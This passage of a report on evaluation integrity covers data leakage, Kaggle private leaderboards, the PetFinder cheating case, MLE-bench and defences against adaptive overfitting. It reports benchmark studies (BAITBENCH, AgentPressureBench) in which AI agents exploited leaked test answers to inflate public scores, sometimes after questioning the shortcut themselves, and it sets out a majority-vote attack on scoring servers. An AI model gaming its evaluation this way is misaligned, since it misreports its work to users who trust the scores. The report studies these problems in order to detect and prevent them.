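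$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{honest}} = \sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$$

The training table contains four rows for every entity in the public test table. For each of these rows, the agent can subtract the predictable part from the target, which leaves the offset plus noise. Averaging the four results gives an estimate of the offset, with a quarter of the noise variance. The agent then adds this estimate to its prediction for the test row. The remaining error is the noise in the test row plus the noise in the average:

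$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{lookup}} = \sqrt{0.1^2 + \frac{0.1^2}{4}} \approx 0.112$$

The lookup cuts the error by almost 90%. A new entity has no rows to average, so the model's best estimate of the offset is zero and the error returns to about 1.005.

| What the checker does | Honest model | Lookup model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the public test table | 1.005 | 0.112 |
| Reruns the same code on the same tables | 1.005 | 0.112 |
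| Pools the rows and splits them again at random | 1.005 | about 0.12 |
| Pools the rows and splits them again by entity | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Scores hidden rows from new entities | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The lookup still works for nearly every test row after a random new split, even though such a split looks like a much stronger check than a rerun. After pooling, each entity has five rows. With a fifth of all rows in the test set, the chance that a test row's other four rows are all in the test set too is $0.2^4$, or one in 625.

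These numbers are illustrative. In the benchmark, the offset accounts for about 40% of the variance in the target and noise for about 20%. If the offset's standard deviation stays at 1, the honest error would be about 1.22 and the lookup error about 0.79. The shortcut helps less at that ratio, but it is still worth taking for an agent optimizing only for the public score.

Prasad and colleagues gave the benchmark to seven agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had 180 planned runs, covering ten versions of every combination of three tasks, three table sizes and two prompts. In 57.1% of their decisions, the two judges found that the submitted solution exploited the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the coin flips. Agents frequently read the test labels in the coin-flip task, but the rate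 there is low partly because the judges counted this as an exploit only if it affected the submitted solution.

The scores on hidden data fit these judgements. In the two regression tasks, the median gap between public and hidden RMSE was 1.005 for solutions judged to be exploiting a shortcut and 0.012 for the others. (The 1.005 is a difference between two errors and matches the worked example only by coincidence.) In the coin-flip task, the median accuracy gap was 25 percentage points for solutions judged to be exploiting a shortcut and half a point for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, so the gaps can't independently confirm their decisions. Still, every regression solution judged to be exploiting a shortcut did worse on the hidden data, and a rerun on the public table would have returned the inflated score.

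Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the rate of exploitation by only 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with a drop of 24.4 points, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

The warning had more effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared pairs of matching runs in which an agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning. Agents explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity before submitting it anyway in 9.7% of the runs without the warning and 26.5% of the runs with it.

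That is much worse than the result Bao and colleagues got by specifying the time of prediction, which was ten clean runs out of ten. The difference could come from the newer models, the type of leak or the instruction itself, and neither study shows which. A utility should tell its agent when the prediction will be made, but it shouldn't treat that instruction as a check for leakage.

### Changing the run to expose a leak

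People who rerun other people's code sometimes find leaks, but usually by reading the code, rebuilding the data pipeline, splitting the data differently or shuffling the labels. Reading the code doesn't require running it, and the other methods change something that a faithful rerun keeps fixed. A working rerun is still a valuable starting point, because the checker needs the original score to measure the effect of each change.

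The best-known example of rebuilding a data pipeline is Kapoor and Narayanan's reanalysis of research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset prepared that way, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. According to their preprint, readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone.

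To test a suspicious column, the checker can remove it and retrain the model. When Bao and colleagues did this with a model an agent had built on records from several Chinese hospitals, its AUPRC fell from 0.28 to 0.14. A drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because removing a good legitimate predictor also lowers the score, so the checker also needs to know when the value became available. To test hard-coded settings, the checker would have to repeat the search without the public answers, which is possible only if the agent delivered the search code or the system logged it.

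Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can detect some data leakage. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, used it on more than 100,000 public data-science notebooks and found that leakage was pervasive. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) reports that this approach is 92.9% accurate for the three kinds of leakage it covers: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of one test set, and preprocessing before the split.

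Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes but raise more false alarms. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) checks each file by putting specific questions to a deliberately small language model. On notebooks labelled by people, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, but only 65% of its warnings were correct, and it didn't detect overlap at all. On code from published papers, another model confirmed only 24% of its most serious warnings, a category that includes leakage. A larger model would probably do better.

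Agent-written code is worth reading because it can contain leakage. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in such code and suggests that agents reproduce mistakes from public code on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Its evidence is a handful of examples, and it notes that the problem is hard to measure because most benchmarks don't publish the final code.

Reading the code cannot reveal a base model's secret pretraining data or where the number 0.37 came from. Column names can also mislead. Bao and colleagues renamed their leaking columns; length of stay, for example, became a "severity index". A filter for suspicious names caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and in none afterwards. A check that traced each column back to its source still caught all ten. This check treats a column with no declared source as a leak, but it would miss a leak whose source was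 falsely declared.

Splitting by entity immediately exposes the lookup in the worked example, and it has also changed the conclusions of real research. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found that performance looked considerably better when recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test data. When each person's recordings were kept in only one of the two, the model's estimates correlated less well with actual blood pressure, which suggests that part of the better performance came from recognising people.

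Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, objects that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. One concern in this debate is that if people differ a lot and the study includes only a few, keeping some of them out of training can leave the model without patterns it needs, so the score may be too pessimistic. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, found some evidence of this effect in their own data but argue that it can't by itself explain the gap between the two kinds of split. They recommend recruiting more people. That seems right for a model that will diagnose new people, since testing it on people it was trained on doesn't measure how well it will do so.

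In practice, the checker also has to know which rows belong to the same group. BAITBENCH's near-duplicate rows have no identifier, so a checker would first have to find rows with almost identical features and then keep them on the same side of the split.

If a checker randomly shuffles the outcome labels, there is nothing real left to predict, and the AUC should be about 0.5. A higher value points to a leak. But if the leak comes from having the same person's recordings in both the training and test data, shuffling the labels row by row can miss it. That person's recordings get conflicting labels, so recognising the person no longer helps and the AUC falls to 0.5.

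Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore shuffle the diagnoses by person, so that all of a person's recordings get the same randomly reassigned diagnosis. They then split the recordings at random, train and score the model, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. With voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom reported having Parkinson's disease, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the model had learned to recognise the people and little or nothing about the disease. With data from a finger-tapping test, the real AUC was clearly higher than most of the shuffled ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease.

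Shuffling can also expose an agent that picked its columns using the whole table, as long as the checker repeats the selection with the shuffled labels. It can't expose the leak in the crew-visits column, because once the utility shuffles the bursts, crew visits no longer predict them and the AUC drops to 0.5, just as it would for a legitimate column such as pipe age. To find that leak, someone at the utility has to ask the crews when they fill in the column.

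## Private held-out data and the Kaggle private leaderboard

Organizers of machine-learning contests have long had to score models without trusting whoever built them. Thousands of strangers may compete for the prize money, and nobody has time to read all their code. Kaggle, which opened in 2010, keeps part of its scoring secret until a contest is over. Someone who gives a task to an agent can also keep part of the scoring secret until the agent has finished.

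### How the leaderboard works

The host of a contest provides the correct answers for the test rows and chooses what share of those rows will produce the public score during the contest, as Google's *Upskill your org in ML/AI with Kaggle* explains. The rest stay private until the end. Kaggle announces the public share at the start and keeps the same rows public throughout, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. The split is usually random, but in time-series contests it is by date. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* adds that entrants usually receive all the test inputs without being told which are public, so they can't treat those rows differently.

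Entrants then submit predictions, often up to five times a day. After each submission they see a score and a rank, both based on the public rows. Packt calls this rank only a rough guide, because it depends on part of the test set.

Entrants also choose which of their submissions will count, up to a limit set by the host, without seeing any private scores. After the deadline, Kaggle scores the chosen submissions on the private rows and publishes the final ranking, in which teams can move up or down.

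Making entrants choose first limits the role of luck. If Kaggle took each team's best private score, a team with 300 submissions would have 300 chances to do well on the private rows by accident. The utility that ordered the burst model can apply the same rule to its agent by letting the agent see a public score during the work, asking it to name one final model, and only then scoring that model on private pipes.

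### One entrant's scores in 2026

In a 2026 contest, 4,355 teams trained adapters, small sets of extra weights for a fixed language model, to solve nine kinds of puzzle. The contest scored each adapter on about 500 hidden problems. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, lists the public and private scores of seven submissions, one of them a reference adapter that Patel used for comparison:

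| Submission | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference adapter | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Version 17 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Version 18 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Run of 5 June | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Run of 6 June | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Version 15 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
| Version 6_7 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The submission with the best private score ranked only fourth by public score, and Patel didn't select it for the final ranking. The reference adapter, which anyone choosing by public score would have picked, had the second-worst private score.

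Patel blames the adapter's drop on overfitting to the public problems. That may be right, but chance could also explain it. All of the scores in the table are multiples of 0.004, which suggests that each part contained 250 problems. The adapter then solved 214 public problems and 208 private ones. For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, the number solved out of 250 has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{250 \times 0.85 \times 0.15} \approx 5.6$$

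and the difference between two such sets has a standard deviation of about 8. A drop of six problems is unremarkable. The large difference in the table did hold up, since version 6_7 came last on both sets by a wide margin.

Small score differences can still change a team's rank a lot. According to Patel, 2,236 teams scored at least 0.85 and only 66 scored above 0.87, so about 2,170 teams finished within roughly five problems of each other. A team in that range could gain or lose a thousand places without its model being any better or worse.

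Teams can also make the public score less informative by tuning to it. Competitors in this contest discussed how a default guess for one of the hardest puzzle types raised the public score but lowered the private one. The private score is a better estimate because nobody could tune to it during the contest, though chance affects it just as much if the two parts are equally large. Still, in *Kaggle Chronicles*, a non-peer-reviewed study of 15 years of contests, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) found that Kaggle users on average produce models that generalise well.

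### Prediction files, submitted code and forecasts

Contests differ in what entrants hand over and in when the test data come into existence, and both affect how someone could cheat.

In the simplest kind of competition, entrants download the test inputs, run their models on their own computers and upload a file of predictions. The host can only rescore the file. An entrant who has the inputs can study them, label them by hand or look for the answers elsewhere, and the host couldn't tell from the file.

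In a code contest, entrants submit a program instead. Kaggle gives them a few example test rows and replaces these with the real test set when they submit, which stops them from studying the hidden inputs. Running the program on the real test set also confirms that it can make predictions for rows the entrant didn't have, but usually doesn't confirm how the entrant trained the model. DrivenData, another contest platform, runs only inference, the step in which a trained model makes its predictions. It says that training takes much of the computing, and that it is thinking about ways to include that step too. The puzzle contest is similar, except that entrants submit weights and the organiser supplies the code that runs them.

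A host who runs the code can also limit time, memory and software. For example, a utility might reject a burst-prediction model that needs a week on twenty processors to score its pipes.

Forecasting contests score entries on events that happen after the deadline. In Kaggle's yearly March Machine Learning Mania, for example, entrants predict the results of the US college basketball tournament before the games. Nobody can obtain the answers in advance because they don't exist yet. Splitting existing data by date and testing on the later rows gives weaker protection, because someone may be able to find those rows.

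### The PetFinder.my fraud

In 2019, the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would be adopted, based on their online profiles. It planned to turn the winning models into tools that help shelters write better profiles. PetFinder.my (2019) announced the results after three months of competition among 2,000 teams. A team of three called BestPetting won the $10,000 top prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1.0, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*.

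Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had finished sixth, was helping the site put the winning solutions to use. While working on BestPetting's code, he found that it contained answers to the test set. The team had probably scraped them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had hidden them in encoded form. The code decoded them through long chains of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten. Andy Koh, the site's founder, said the team had done this to keep its score "realistic".

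By Minixhofer's calculation, the model would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers and finished around 100th.

The published numbers are not quite consistent. Correcting one prediction in ten should remove roughly a tenth of the error, which would raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.49. To reach 0.912, the team would have needed to insert far more answers, and a score that high would have looked unrealistic. Vice may have given a score from a different stage of the contest, or the program may have used more answers than the article describes. Either way, without the stolen answers the team would have placed about 100th instead of first.

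Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a former top-ranked competitor whom it considered the key person behind the fraud. Pleskov apologised on the team's behalf and said he intended to return the prize money. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai.

The team had obtained the answers by another route, so the private leaderboard counted the stolen answers as good predictions in the final ranking. A private score can be trusted only if the answers stay secret, which is hard to ensure when they describe events on a public website.

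Rerunning the winning program on the same test set would have given the same high score. Scoring it on pets listed after the contest would probably have exposed the fraud immediately. The program had no stored answers for those pets, so its score would have dropped to about 0.43. Reading the code did expose the fraud, but that happened only because someone needed the program to work on a real website. Minixhofer argued that Kaggle should make all solutions public. The rules required an open-source licence, but a team could comply without publishing its code.

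The utility faces the same risk if its city publishes a list of emergency road repairs. An agent with internet access could look up the streets and work out which pipes in the private data had burst, even if the utility withheld the answers. The utility therefore has to check what the agent could access while it worked, including the network, shared drives and old copies of the table.

### Leaks that private rows share

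Even a completely secret test set can't expose a leak that it shares with the training data. Suppose the utility sets aside a random fifth of its pipes before the agent starts and never shows the agent any data about them. The crew-visits column is filled in for those pipes too, so the burst model passes the private test but fails the following January.

Private held-out data are good for catching shortcuts that work only on the public rows. Copied public labels are useless on other rows, and so is a threshold that happens to suit the public test set. The entity lookup in BAITBENCH fails on private data only because the entities there are new. The utility should therefore set aside whole pipes, or whole streets if neighbouring pipes tend to burst together. It would need data from a different time or source to catch the crew-visits leak.

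### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is OpenAI's benchmark for agents, built from Kaggle contests. The team started with 5,673 completed contests, removed those in Kaggle's less strictly vetted community category, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for the benchmark and another seven for developing agents. The tasks include classifying images, scoring essays and predicting what shoppers will buy.

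For each contest, the agent gets the original description, the data and up to 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. A local program scores the file, and the benchmark compares the score with a saved copy of Kaggle's private leaderboard to determine whether the predictions would have won a medal. Chan and colleagues chose the private leaderboard because they found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

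MLE-bench is stricter than Kaggle in that it gives the agent no public score. The agent can send its submission file to a checking program any number of times, but the program only reports whether the format is valid. To compare its own models, the agent has to set aside some of the training data for validation.

An agent can choose badly in the same way as an entrant. Chan and colleagues let an agent based on GPT-4o work for 100 hours and scored its current best solution every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell because the agent had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

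This problem also affects the benchmark's main results. The best agent at the time, based on o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. With eight attempts at each contest, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of the contests. The models are long out of date, but the difference between the two ways of counting still matters. The second figure counts a contest as a success if any of the eight attempts would have won a medal, but a user without the private answers might not pick that attempt.

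Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets, usually putting 10% in the test set. They made exceptions where a random tenth would have been a poor test. For a contest on lung disease, they kept each patient's data together, and for one on fashion purchases, they used the last seven days as the test set. Kaggle had released the original test answers for a few contests, so they could keep the original split for those.

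The benchmark's rules forbid agents from writing predictions by hand, because a language model might remember the answers from its pretraining. Agents also may not look at other people's solutions. To detect cheating, a language model reads the logs and code for signs that the agent wrote its predictions without a model, called another language model for help or tried to reach unauthorised resources. Another program compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the contest and flags it if the similarity is above 60%.

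Chan and colleagues applied both detectors to the medal-winning submissions. The first flagged 14.1% of those from the o1-preview agent as handwritten, but human reviewers rejected every flag. The second found no plagiarism.

The new splits also raise doubts, several of which Chan and colleagues discuss. The most basic is that the test rows aren't really private, because they come from training data that Kaggle published with the answers included, and anyone can download it. The test works only if the agent can't reach those files and the base model hasn't memorised them. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows from Kaggle's Titanic passenger data after seeing the first few.

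To look for contamination, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest's main page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but they concern memory of the contests and winning strategies more than memory of individual test rows. Chan and colleagues do not claim that the results will hold for later models.

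It's also unclear how fairly the benchmark compares agents with people. The human medallists were scored on a different test set, and when many teams are as close together as in the puzzle contest, a slightly easier or harder set can change who gets a medal. Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored about the same on the old and new sets, and that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. These checks rule out large differences in difficulty, but small ones could remain.

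Agents also often have less training data than the original entrants, because the new test rows come out of the training set. In a contest on kidney images, Chan and colleagues had eight training images and used three of them for the test, so a single unusual image could change the result. But agents can use methods that didn't exist when people competed.

Chan and colleagues excluded contests where the training and test data came from different distributions, because they couldn't recreate such a test from the training data alone. The exclusion makes sense, but it makes a medal in MLE-bench weak evidence of how a model would do on a new population.

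### AgentPressureBench

MLE-bench hides all the test answers from the agent. Chen and colleagues prepared mostly Kaggle-based data in a similar way for AgentPressureBench, their benchmark of 34 tasks, but left the answers to a public evaluation file in the agent's folder. Each task also has training data and a private evaluation set that the agent never sees. The agent edits a small software project for up to 30 rounds. After each round, the system computes a public and a private score, and a simulated user reports only the public one and demands a better result.

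They ran 13 agents three times on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs, and classified 403 of them (30%) as exploiting the public answers. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for the model families fit 403. Agents exploited the answers in all 34 tasks, and only one agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, never did. The rate was 61.0% for agents based on GPT models and 27.3% for those based on Claude models.

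Language models made these classifications by reading the code, without using the private scores. In a sample that people also labelled, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 92.1% of the time. Most of its errors were missed exploitation, so the true count is probably higher than 403. GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents it judged.

Judging the code separately from the scores is an advantage over BAITBENCH, whose judges had seen the hidden results. It would let Chen and colleagues test independently whether exploiting runs have larger gaps between their public and private scores. They report a larger gap for GPT-based agents than for Claude-based ones, but they don't give an average for the 403 runs. The claim that the public gains failed to carry over is therefore partly true by definition, and how true it is depends on the shortcut.

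Copying the public answers into the predictions can't raise the score on private rows. In a task on locating characters in old Japanese documents, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 converted the public answers into predictions and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public rows and 0.00 on the private rows.

But an agent that copies answers can still deliver a working model. In a task on writing out Russian text the way it would be spoken, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.97 on the private set. Its program copied the answer when there was one and otherwise used ordinary rules. When Chen and colleagues forbade the shortcut, the agent scored 0.97 on both sets. Cheating didn't change the private score, so only the gap between the public and private scores would have made a checker suspicious.

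Training on the public rows contaminates the public score, but it also gives the model a little more data, which could slightly improve its private score.

Agents that did better on private data also tended to exploit the public answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 13 agents after five rounds. A good private score is therefore poor evidence that an agent followed the rules, at least when the agent can access the public answers.

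Chen and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the exploitation. For each prompt, they ran four agents once on each of three tasks. All twelve runs exploited the public answers under the normal prompt. When the prompt described the file as a held-out test and asked agents not to train or tune on it, nine still did. When it ruled out using the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, only one did. In BAITBENCH, a warning lowered the rate by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The more specific wording may explain the difference, but twelve runs are too few to be sure. The utility can avoid relying on instructions by keeping the public answers on a separate machine that returns only a score.

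Some of the private sets in AgentPressureBench are very small. The Titanic task has 45 passengers in its private set. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a score on 45 cases has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. A set that small is enough to expose an agent that copied every public answer, but it could easily miss one whose tuning had inflated its public score by three points.

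## How repeated scoring makes a private test set less reliable

Even if the utility keeps its test answers on a separate machine, each score the machine returns reveals a little about them. Suppose the machine holds 3,600 yes-or-no answers and reports accuracy exactly. The agent submits a file of guesses, changes one guess and submits the file again. If the accuracy rises, the new guess is right; otherwise, the old one was. By repeating this for each guess, the agent can learn every answer in 3,601 submissions.

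An agent that did this would be easy to catch, because nobody improves a model by changing one prediction at a time. Adaptive overfitting is a more ordinary problem. It needs only the scores and can happen when an agent is honestly trying to improve its model.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets much further with a few hundred submissions. It doesn't require a model or even a look at the data. They throw away the guesses that score badly, but flipping them works slightly better:

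1. Generate $k$ files, each with $n$ random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Submit every file and write down its accuracy.
3. If a file scored below 50%, flip all its guesses. A file that was 49% right is now 51% right.
4. For each row, take the majority vote of the $k$ files, and submit the result.

With 3,600 answers, a random file gets 1,800 right on average, with a standard deviation of 30. After the flips, every file is at or above 1,800, and the average is about 1,824, or 50.7%. That is a tiny advantage, but voting adds up the advantages of all the files. With 400 files, an average of 202.7 vote correctly on any given row, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right whenever more than 200 do, which happens about 60% of the time. In general, the accuracy of the vote is roughly

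$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For 400 submissions and 3,600 answers, the formula gives 60.6% accuracy on the test set. An agent that used the same 400 submissions to change one guess at a time would reach only 55.5%. On any other data, the vote still gets 50%, the same as chance.

Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the false gain, and quadrupling the number of answers halves it. The formula is an approximation that is accurate when the gain is small. A more exact calculation gives about 79% for 3,600 submissions and 94% for 14,400.

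Making 400 submissions would take 80 days at Kaggle's usual limit of five a day. An agent that can call the scoring machine without a limit could make all 400 in seconds.

Rounding the scores doesn't help much. According to Blum and Hardt, the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.7 percentage points for 3,600 answers, so a host could round to whole percentages and still be vulnerable. The attacker also doesn't need to know which rows count towards the score. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 random answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final vote scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

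### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. They call the method the Ladder, and it works with a loss, such as the error rate, where lower is better:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as 0.01, and start with no best loss on record.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its loss on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the best loss on record by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, report it, and record it as the new best.
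4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Someone who submits 400 random files to the Ladder mostly sees the same score. They can't tell which files were slightly better than chance, so they don't know which ones to flip.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of $k$ submissions, even if the participant chooses each one after seeing all the earlier responses. With a suitable step size, the reported loss $R_t$ after $t$ submissions satisfies, with high probability,

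$$\left|\min_{i \le t} R(f_i) - R_t\right| \le O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the loss that submission $i$ would have on new cases from the same population. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so a participant gains very little by submitting more. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

The proof relies on the feedback telling the participant little. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and each reported improvement is larger than the step $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements. Their timing and reported values determine all the feedback. The number of possible feedback histories is therefore small enough that the hidden set is unlikely to be badly misleading in any of them.

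The Ladder gives no guarantee for submissions that fail to set a new best. This is a limitation, but a guarantee for every submission would be much harder to provide. Blum and Hardt cite results showing that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ questions when each may depend on the earlier answers.

The guarantee is also loose at realistic sizes. For 400 submissions and 3,600 answers, the full formula bounds the error at about 22 percentage points with 95% probability, even with the best step size, which is too loose to tell a score of 60% from one of 50%. The Ladder did far better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where its error was about the size expected from the luckiest random file. With 400 files and 3,600 answers, that is roughly 2.5 points.

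Hosts may not know what step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A submission has to beat the previous best by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in loss between the two submissions.

They tried this version on a real Kaggle contest, Photo Quality Prediction, with 200 teams, 3,600 public test cases and 8,400 private ones. Recomputing the leaderboards from 1,785 submissions hardly changed the ranking. In the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed order on the public one. The contest showed little overfitting to prevent, since scores were, if anything, slightly worse on the public cases. The result is therefore evidence that the Ladder wouldn't spoil an honest contest, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

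With very small test sets, the Ladder can fail badly. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a dataset with 1,000 columns unrelated to the outcome and only about 40 public test cases. Their attacker submits one model per column, keeps the column that caused the last reported improvement, and then tries adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the error was about 0.4 on the public cases, although it should have been close to 1 on new cases. This doesn't contradict the Ladder's guarantee, which is too weak to be useful with 40 cases. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest reporting an average over random resamples of the test cases, which makes small improvements harder to identify.

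### The reusable holdout

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another defence, the reusable holdout. The checker has a copy of the agent's training data as well as the hidden data. When the agent asks for a score, the checker computes it on both and compares the two scores.

If the two scores are close, the checker returns the one from the training data. The agent could have computed that score itself, so it learns only that the two roughly agree. If they are far apart, the checker returns the hidden score with a small random amount added. After doing this a fixed number of times, the checker stops answering. The threshold for "close" also includes a random amount, so the agent can't work out exactly where it lies.

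Suppose the utility sets the threshold at about 0.03. A burst model with an AUC of 0.81 on the training pipes and 0.80 on the hidden ones gets the response 0.81 and uses none of the budget. A version that has memorised the training pipes might have an AUC of 0.95 on them and 0.78 on the hidden ones, so it gets a response near 0.78 and uses up one unit of the budget. In theory, the agent can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

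But many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly and would use up the budget within a few questions, even if they also worked well on new cases. The checker can avoid this by comparing the hidden data with a validation set that the agent has but doesn't train on.

Blum and Hardt point out that the main method in Dwork and colleagues' related work requires the host to withhold the whole test set, including the inputs. Contests in which entrants download the inputs and upload predictions cannot do this, but a checker who receives code or weights can easily keep the inputs secret.

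### What happened in real contests

Contestants seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial adaptive overfitting. The clearest exceptions tended to have small test sets, or different kinds of rows in the public and private sets. Bönisch and Losaria's later study of Kaggle supports the same conclusion.

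The two are compatible because the theory describes what someone could extract from the scores if they tried. Most contestants want a model that does well on the private rows, and many have their own validation data. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the public score only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. They also found that the leading models in the photo contest made largely the same mistakes. Testing ten such models creates far fewer chances for a lucky high score than testing ten independent ones.

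But a contestant who tunes many small settings on a small public set can still fool themselves. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes this in unusual detail. Contestants had to produce three measurements of muscles in ultrasound images, with 103 images in the public set and 206 in the private one. The score was an average error, so lower was better. Kooklan, a person working alone, finished 69th of 690 teams and afterwards compared how 65 individual changes affected the public and private scores.

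Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Late in the contest, Kooklan made 20 smaller corrections, such as adding half a degree to the angles from one make of scanner. Only nine of these moved both scores in the same direction, about what chance would give. Together, the corrections in the final entry improved the public score by 0.00921 and worsened the private score by 0.00025.

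The late tuning did almost no harm to the model, but it made the public score overstate the progress by about 0.009. The entry's full gap was larger, with scores of 0.239 on the public set and 0.276 on the private set. A public program that Kooklan ran unchanged had a gap nearly as large, so the private images were probably harder, or other people had also tuned that program to the public set.

Kooklan estimates that a correction had to change the public score by about 0.011 to 0.017 for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. Kooklan chose most of the late corrections based on changes of 0.002 to 0.004. A Ladder with a step of 0.01 would have hidden most changes of that size, so Kooklan could have stopped earlier.

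Being cautious didn't reliably help. Kooklan built one entry to guard against overfitting, applying a single correction to all the lengths instead of a separate one for each scanner. It did worse on the private images than the entry it was meant to guard against. With 103 images, tuning even one setting was enough to pick up noise.

### Agents that search on the score

Roelofs and colleagues studied people who worked under daily submission limits. An agent that gets a score every minute collects 1,440 scores in a day, which would take a person limited to five submissions a day more than nine months.

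The damage from repeated scoring depends mainly on how the agent uses the scores. Suppose it builds 1,440 equally good models that are 80% accurate and make independent errors, then picks the one that scores best on 3,600 hidden answers. The winner's score will be about two percentage points too high. With the same number of submissions, the majority-vote attack raises the score by 19 points on pure noise, because it combines information from all the scores instead of using only the best one.

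Agents' searches probably fall somewhere between these extremes. An agent that tries one idea at a time and keeps the occasional clear improvement is close to the harmless end. Some systems run an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of programs, uses their scores to choose which to develop further, and combines parts of the best. This search uses many scores at once, as does an agent that blends 50 models with weights tuned to the hidden answers. The finding about human contestants is not a good reason to trust the scores of agents that work this way.

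Training time limits how many new models an agent can score. If each model takes half an hour to train, the agent can score only 48 in a day. But adjustments like Kooklan's, which change the predictions after training, take almost no time, so an agent could try thousands of them on one trained model.

There is little direct evidence about how far agents overfit to scores alone. In both BAITBENCH and AgentPressureBench, the agents could open the file with the public answers, and many did, so their inflated public scores may come from reading the answers rather than from overfitting to scores.

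Limits on submissions work only if the host knows who is submitting. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, quote the organisers of a dental imaging contest that ranked only each team's latest submission. The organisers later found several accounts, apparently run by one group, with identical scores across many test cases, and removed the duplicates. The utility could get around a limit without any deceit if it started 20 agent runs, each limited to 50 scores, and kept the best result. Together the runs could use up to 1,000 scores, so the limit has to cover all of them combined.

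Scores on a private test set also accumulate over the years. Cioppa and colleagues report that by 2024 the ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The majority-vote formula would be misleading here, because a random guess at a whole grid of coloured squares is almost never right, and a developer would learn almost nothing from a long list of zeros. The scores also went to many different teams. But with only 100 tasks, a developer who keeps whichever version solves one more task can easily be choosing one that was just lucky.

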